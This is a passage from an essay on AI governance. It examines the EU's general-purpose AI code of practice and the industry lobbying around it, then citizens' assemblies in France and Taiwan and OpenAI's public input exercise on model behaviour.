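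Companies won on data collected by others. None of the final chapter's five measures requires a developer to check a collection of books that somebody else assembled, although Meta had trained models on LibGen, a database of millions of pirated books. Copyright owners did better on data from companies' own web crawlers. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) would have required only "best efforts" to obey machine-readable objections other than the standard file for web crawlers. According to *Final AI Code of Practice published by European Commission*, an account by NEMO, a network of museum organisations, signatories must now recognise other methods once standards bodies adopt them, or once they are widely used and have EU endorsement. Signatories must also keep their crawlers off known piracy sites.

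The code also kept its requirement for outside evaluation. A participant from a non-profit organisation told the campaigners that companies had resisted this requirement, though far less than they resisted the copyright rules. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test an advanced model unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or they cannot find an evaluator after a proper search. Once the model is on sale, they must give some outside researchers free access to it, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days.

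California dropped a similar audit requirement two months later, under pressure from some of the same companies. One likely reason for the difference is that the AI Act already required developers to evaluate their most advanced models, so in Brussels the companies were negotiating how to do it. A weakness of the European rule is that the company appoints the evaluators.

### Who signed

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's company xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta, which had attacked the second draft as "regulatory overreach", was not listed, nor were any of the big Chinese developers. The April list had 28 names, but the companies no longer listed in September were small.

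Since signing was voluntary, a company could ask for changes in return for its signature. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* argued that some officials had made Big Tech signatures the measure of the code's success, which gave companies leverage when they threatened not to sign. One civil society participant said that without those signatures the code would be "a joke". The American government added to the pressure by sending the Commission a letter objecting to the code, according to Euronews (2025).

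The threat had limits, however. A company that stays out must still obey the Act and prove its compliance to the regulator without the code. Meta refused to sign, and the code went ahead. Google signed despite its objections. It wrote in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version was closer to Europe's economic goals than the first, but that the Act and the code still risked slowing AI in Europe.

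The chairs of the safety chapter wrote that they had faced difficult trade-offs and legal constraints, and that the result was the best framework of its kind in the world. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, defended the code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders". IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reported that industry groups mostly found the code too restrictive, while campaigners found its drafters too deferential to technology companies. The changes between drafts went in both directions, and they are better evidence of whether the drafters struck a fair balance than these complaints, which each side had reason to make whatever the text contained.

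### Enforcement, and a delay

The Act's rules for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for new models until August 2026 and cannot do so for older ones until August 2027. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission could now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

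An amending law called the Digital Omnibus has delayed other parts of the Act. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The law postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. These duties are separate from those in the code. The law also added a ban on apps that make fake nude pictures of people.

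Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which investigated the code, blamed the Omnibus largely on lobbying by big technology companies. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* summarises their January 2026 analysis, which argued that the Commission had adopted the companies' main messages. *Record lobby cash shapes EU pro-business agenda, campaigners say* (2026) reports that Meta spent more than €10 million on lobbying, the most of any company. It also reports that the journalism cooperative Investigate Europe accused the EU of copying lobbyists' text into rules that let data centres keep their environmental impact secret. Brussels denied the claim.

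The technology companies wanted weaker rules and spent heavily to get them, but others wanted a delay too. The Commission's stated reason for a delay was that the technical standards needed for compliance were not ready. Dozens of European firms, including Airbus, had also publicly asked for a pause in July 2025, and many of them would be using high-risk systems rather than selling AI models. The Commission's messages were similar to the technology companies', which shows that it agreed with them, but not that it would have kept to the original dates without their lobbying.

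### How easily Europe can change its mind

The chairs of the safety chapter expected parts of it to become outdated quickly, so they asked the Commission to review it regularly, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. They gave the example of the Act's presumption that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Only a handful of models had passed that threshold when the Act was adopted, but the chairs cited estimates that hundreds would within a few years.

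Revising the code is far easier than shortening copyright. No treaty sets a minimum number of risks that a developer must assess, and nobody holds a right under the code that a government might have to pay compensation for removing. Even the Act, an ordinary statute, was amended two years after its adoption. If the drafters were wrong about discrimination or pirated books, their successors can correct the mistake while the people it harmed can still benefit.

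The code is equally easy to weaken, and every review gives an advantage to groups with permanent staff. Many of the civil society organisations had only one or two people to follow the whole process, and a source at one of them said that big technology firms had more policy staff than all these organisations combined. A campaigner who gets a safeguard into the code may have to defend it every two years, whereas the songwriters' heirs had to win only once, in 1998, to keep old songs in copyright for another 20 years.

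## Asking citizens chosen by lot

Nearly everyone who worked on the European code of practice had come forward because they or their employers had something at stake. The organisers of a citizens' assembly recruit people who have not come forward, usually by contacting telephone numbers or addresses at random. France held the largest climate assembly up to that time, the Citizens' Convention for Climate, between October 2019 and June 2020. *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) describes what a group of 30 researchers saw when they sat in on it.

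### How the French convention worked

President Emmanuel Macron announced the convention after months of Yellow Vest protests over a planned rise in the carbon tax and other grievances. His prime minister asked it for ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice".

Recruiters started with 300,000 randomly generated telephone numbers and reached 11,400 people, whom they asked about their circumstances and whether they would take part. From those who were willing, the organisers picked 190 to fill quotas for age, gender, education, region, type of settlement and job. About 160 took part. They received €84 a day, plus help with childcare and lost income, so that people with little money could come.

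A committee drawn from think tanks, unions, business and universities set the agenda and invited the experts. The organisers assigned the citizens at random to five groups, on housing, work, transport, food and consumption. Over seven long weekends, the groups questioned the experts, argued, and drafted proposals with help from professional facilitators. Between weekends, technical advisers assessed the drafts and lawyers turned them into legal language.

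At the last session, the whole convention voted on the groups' proposals, which the organisers had bundled into 44 blocks. Members rejected one block, a cut in the working week from 35 hours to 28, and approved the other 43, which contained 149 measures. Most blocks got at least 85% of the votes, but a lower speed limit on motorways got only 60%. The members' report was 460 pages long. The convention cost €6.7 million.

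### How a sample drawn by lot differs from volunteers

The hypothetical town that illustrated Britain's consultation on AI training can also illustrate the effects of choosing citizens by lot and of setting quotas. Creators make up 5% of its 100,000 residents, and 90% of them want licences in all cases, compared with 40% of other residents.

Suppose the town invites 5,000 residents at random. One in five of the creators accepts, but only one in 25 of the others, which gives 240 volunteers. The organisers then choose 100 of them, using a quota so that creators make up 5% of the assembly, the same as their share of the town's population.

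| Group | Share who are creators | Share who want licences in all cases |
|---|---|---|
| The whole town | 5% | 42.5% |
| People who answered the open consultation | 84% | 82% |
| Volunteers after a random invitation | 21% | 50% |
| The assembly, after the quota | 5% | 42.5% |

The last figure is an average over many possible draws. In a single assembly of 100, chance could easily move it by five points or more in either direction. More seriously, a quota corrects only for what the organisers thought to measure. If residents who dislike AI companies are more willing than others to spend a weekend discussing them, the assembly will still over-represent those residents.

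Something like this happened in France, where the convention's members matched the public fairly well in their politics but cared more about the environment and trusted other people more. Unlike the organisers of Britain's climate assembly, the French organisers had not asked about attitudes to climate change when choosing members.

Drawing lots also brings in people who do not know that they have a stake. A teacher who would later want to stage an old musical had no reason to write to Congress in 1998, but a lottery could have selected her. Neither Congress in 1998 nor the European Union in 2011 asked a group chosen this way how long copyright should last.

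### What the French government did with the advice

Macron had promised to send the convention's proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or to the government. A week after the final vote he accepted 146 of the 149 and rejected three: a change to the preamble of the constitution, a 4% tax on company dividends, and the lower speed limit. The government then reworked many of the others in a bill, which drew more than 7,000 proposed amendments in the National Assembly before it passed in July 2021. Macron had agreed to one referendum, on adding climate to the constitution, but failed to get the parliamentary approval he needed to hold it. *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate* (Courant, 2021) called the affair a cautionary tale about a state promising what it cannot deliver.

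The members met again in February 2021 and gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10. About 20 of them voted zero on measure after measure, however closely the government had followed the proposal, so the average partly reflects a protest. But their complaint had substance, because the government's own study estimated that its bill would achieve between half and two-thirds of the required cut in emissions, and France's High Council on Climate suspected that the true figure was lower.

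People who have counted the results disagree about how much of the advice survived. *What to learn from three French Citizens' Assemblies*, by Bourdeaud and Ollivier, two activists who wanted the whole package, counts the results two years after the convention. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) covers a longer period.

| Count | Adopted as proposed | Adopted in part or in modified form | Not adopted |
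|---|---|---|---|
| Bourdeaud and Ollivier | 12% (18 proposals) | 70% (105) | 17% (26) |
| Averchenkova and colleagues | 20% | 51% | 29% |

The government therefore took up more of the convention's proposals than is commonly thought. By the later count, about seven in ten were adopted in full or in modified form, and several had not been part of French political debate before. But the middle column could include anything from a small change of wording to a measure with its main purpose removed. Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government preferred incentives to regulation. A subsidy for insulating houses may count as a modified form of a legal duty to insulate them, though the two could save very different amounts of energy. The researchers also found that detailed proposals fared better, which suggests that the lawyers and technical advisers helped.

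France kept holding assemblies after this disappointment. In November 2025, another assembly adopted 20 recommendations on school hours, including a 9 a.m. start for older pupils, according to Bürgerrat's *French citizens' assembly calls for school reforms* (2025).

### Taiwan's afternoon online

Taiwan tried a much quicker method. Criminals there were buying social media advertisements that used the names of famous people, such as Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, to sell fake investments. On 23 March 2024 the Ministry of Digital Affairs, then led by Audrey Tang, brought 447 people together by video for one afternoon.

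The event was a deliberative poll, in which a sample of people answer the same survey before and after discussing the subject. Participants judge policies that the organisers have written, whereas the French members drafted their own. The official subject was also wider than fraud. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists four topics. One was whether platforms should regulate themselves or the government should supervise them more, and the other three were about how platforms should use AI against false information.

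The ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and got 1,760 valid replies, a response rate of less than 1%. It chose participants by gender, age and place of residence, and divided them into 44 groups of about ten. They watched two short videos, read a booklet that experts had reviewed, and talked on a platform that timed speakers and prompted quiet people to join in. Each group then put two questions to a panel of eight experts. Liu (2024) reports in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* that 436 people completed both surveys.

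Tang has said that the group matched the population in education and occupation, among other things. The figures in the Taiwanese Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* make that hard to believe. Only 12% of participants had no college education, and 93% used a computer or the internet at work, although the organisers had aimed for about half. People who work online were presumably more willing to spend an afternoon online, but this kind of fraud may do the most harm to people who know less about the internet.

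The survey also let participants agree with almost everything. Afterwards, 85% agreed that platforms should be primarily responsible for protecting information, and 86% agreed that the government should be. At least 71% must have agreed with both, so the answers do little to settle the first of the four topics.

Tang says that the assembly produced three ideas about advertising and that more than 85% of participants were happy with the package. The ministry's published results do not list the three ideas or a vote on them. But four days after the event, in a conversation published by SayIt (2024), Tang did tell visiting students that participants favoured digital signatures for advertisements and more oversight of platforms.

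All three ideas appear in some form in the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, which Taiwan promulgated on 31 July 2024 (Taipei Times, 2025). The right-hand column below follows *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a guide by the law firm Winkler Partners.

| Idea, as Tang describes it | What the act says |
|---|---|
| Advertisers should sign their advertisements digitally | Platforms must verify who places and who pays for an advertisement; a digital signature is one of several permitted methods |
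| A platform should be liable for losses from unsigned scam advertisements | A platform may share liability if it fails to act on a suspected scam within 24 hours of learning of it |
| The government should slow connections to platforms that ignore the rules | Officials may restrict a platform's traffic, or block it, for serious or persistent breaches |

Tang's summary, "So, it became law", gives the assembly too much credit. Taiwanese law already restricted fake investment advertisements on platforms in 2023 (Taipei Times, 2023). Three weeks before the assembly met, Tang said that draft amendments on digital signatures had support from several parties (Taipei Times, 2024). The cabinet approved its anti-fraud package on 9 May, less than seven weeks after the assembly (Focus Taiwan, *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content*, 2024). The participants probably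 did not start this legislation, but they may have made its harsher parts easier to defend. Tang stresses that the ideas deal with how platforms and advertisers behave and do not censor content, and that people of all ages and occupations thought them proportionate, which could help a minister facing Google and Meta.

The act seems to have had some effect. In May 2025 the ministry fined Meta about $34,000 over two Facebook advertisements that did not disclose who was behind them. Tang says that advertisements impersonating other people fell by more than 94% within a year of the law taking effect. That figure measures advertisements, not money lost, and some fraudsters may have moved to private messages or telephone calls. But if the count is right, such a large fall would be hard to explain without the new rules.

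### Asking the public how AI models should behave

Developers, as well as legislatures, make rules for AI. A developer decides how its model should answer a question about abortion, or whether it may write a violent story, and those decisions affect everyone who uses the model.

In 2023 Anthropic asked about a thousand Americans to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot, and trained an experimental model on the results. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a different kind of exercise, run two years later with about a thousand people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each participant read five to 20 requests to a chatbot on subjects where people disagree about the best answer, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking.

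OpenAI compared these preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement by chance would be 50% if OpenAI counted pairs of answers, as its mention of "pairwise preferences" suggests. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

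Researchers and AI models then looked for patterns in the disagreements and drafted changes to the Model Spec. For example, a researcher noticed that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some of the proposed changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. They weighed the participants' preferences against the company's safety policy, its product plans and dangers that participants had not considered, such as mass political manipulation.

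The exercise was closer to an opinion survey than to a citizens' assembly. OpenAI did not draw participants by lot, and it required them to read English. They worked alone, judged individual answers without weighing one principle against another, and never saw the final proposals. OpenAI acknowledges most of this, and published the data so that others could check its work. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that OpenAI is investing in such methods to help "keep humanity in control of how AI is used". But OpenAI's staff chose the questions, interpreted the participants' judgments and decided what to do about them.

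The main difference between advising a company and advising a legislature is that a company can act faster, but its decisions bind only itself. OpenAI can adopt a suggestion within weeks and apply it in every country where it operates, whereas Macron could not get a referendum through his own parliament. But OpenAI can also drop the change a month later without a vote, and Google and Meta don't have to follow it. Taiwan's act binds every large advertising platform that the ministry lists, and officials can fine platforms that don't comply. Citizens can also vote against a government that ignores them, while unhappy users can only complain or switch to another chatbot.

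### Objections to assemblies, and some replies

Whoever organises an assembly can influence its answer. The French committee designed the five groups around the use of energy, which left nuclear power largely undiscussed. It often did not explain why it had invited particular experts, and it gave them turns to speak but no chance to challenge one another's evidence. Members learned the voting rules only hours before the final votes, and because they voted on blocks of measures, they could not reject one measure without rejecting the rest of its block. In copyright, an assembly asked how long a songwriter's family should receive an income might well choose a longer term than one asked how long readers should wait before they can copy a book freely.

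But the French members were not easy to steer. When economists came to discuss the carbon tax, a few members interrupted to say they were not there to make up for the government's failures, and the convention never returned to the subject. Some of the organisers wanted referendums on the proposals, but the members agreed to request them only for two constitutional changes and a new crime of "ecocide". Giraudet and colleagues conclude that the members remained responsible for what they proposed. That is convincing for people who had nine months to get used to their role. The Taiwanese participants had an afternoon and a list of options, and depended much more on whoever wrote the list. Parliamentary hearings, including the Senate's on copyright in 1995, have the same weakness. An assembly's organisers could do better by letting supporters and opponents of a measure choose the experts together.

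Critics also say that ordinary people do not know enough. The French members relied heavily on outside experts, and 92% of those surveyed named experts among their most important sources. Yet nobody could tell them whether their 149 measures would together cut emissions by 40%. They had only rough ratings of each measure, which arrived days before the final vote. Senators depend on experts too, and weighing interests takes no technical training. But anyone who votes on a measure needs to understand what it would do, and the evidence from Taiwan on this point is mixed. Participants' average score on a knowledge quiz rose only from 3.5 to 4.0, though support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell from 83% to 56% during the afternoon, so many people reconsidered after hearing the arguments.

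Discussion changed minds in both countries, but in France anger may have influenced members' views on the carbon tax as much as argument did. At the first session, 72 of the 136 members who answered a survey supported raising the tax. Support dropped after the outburst, and by the last session 57% favoured waiting five years before even discussing an increase.

Voters don't elect the members of these assemblies and can't remove them. The philosopher Cristina Lafont worries that assemblies are "democratic shortcuts" that bypass everyone else. Some French members' views support her concern. Only 19% of those surveyed at the start said they would speak for the wider public, while 36% said they would speak for themselves. Some opposed referendums because the public would not be as "enlightened" as they had become. Among French people who had heard of the convention, 74% doubted that its members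 were representative. Yet more than 65% of the public supported each of the measures that researchers asked about, and a majority liked the idea of a permanent assembly with a veto over parliament.

The usual reply is that an assembly only gives advice. Elected politicians can reject it, or voters can decide, as in Ireland, where voters followed the assembly's recommendation in two of the three referendums held after citizens' assemblies. This is a good answer, but it means a government is not being undemocratic when it rejects an assembly's advice. The government does owe the members an explanation, just as the European Commission owed one to its advisers on recording copyright.

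Foreigners and people not yet born are the hardest to include. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that everyone should have a part in governing AI because everyone will feel its impact. No national assembly could meet that standard, since an American law on AI models also affects people who use them in Kenya. A company can recruit abroad more easily. OpenAI's thousand participants included Kenyans, but only those who could read English.

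Citizens' assemblies, like elected parliaments, leave out people in other countries and future generations. Some theorists expect assemblies to treat these people better than parliaments do, because members have time to think about distant effects and no election to win. Members of the French assembly asked their government to pause trade talks, notably over an agreement with Canada, until environmental conditions could be added, but this was still a French view of what was good for the rest of the world. Organisers could ask a witness to argue for future generations, but nobody can check whether those generations would agree.
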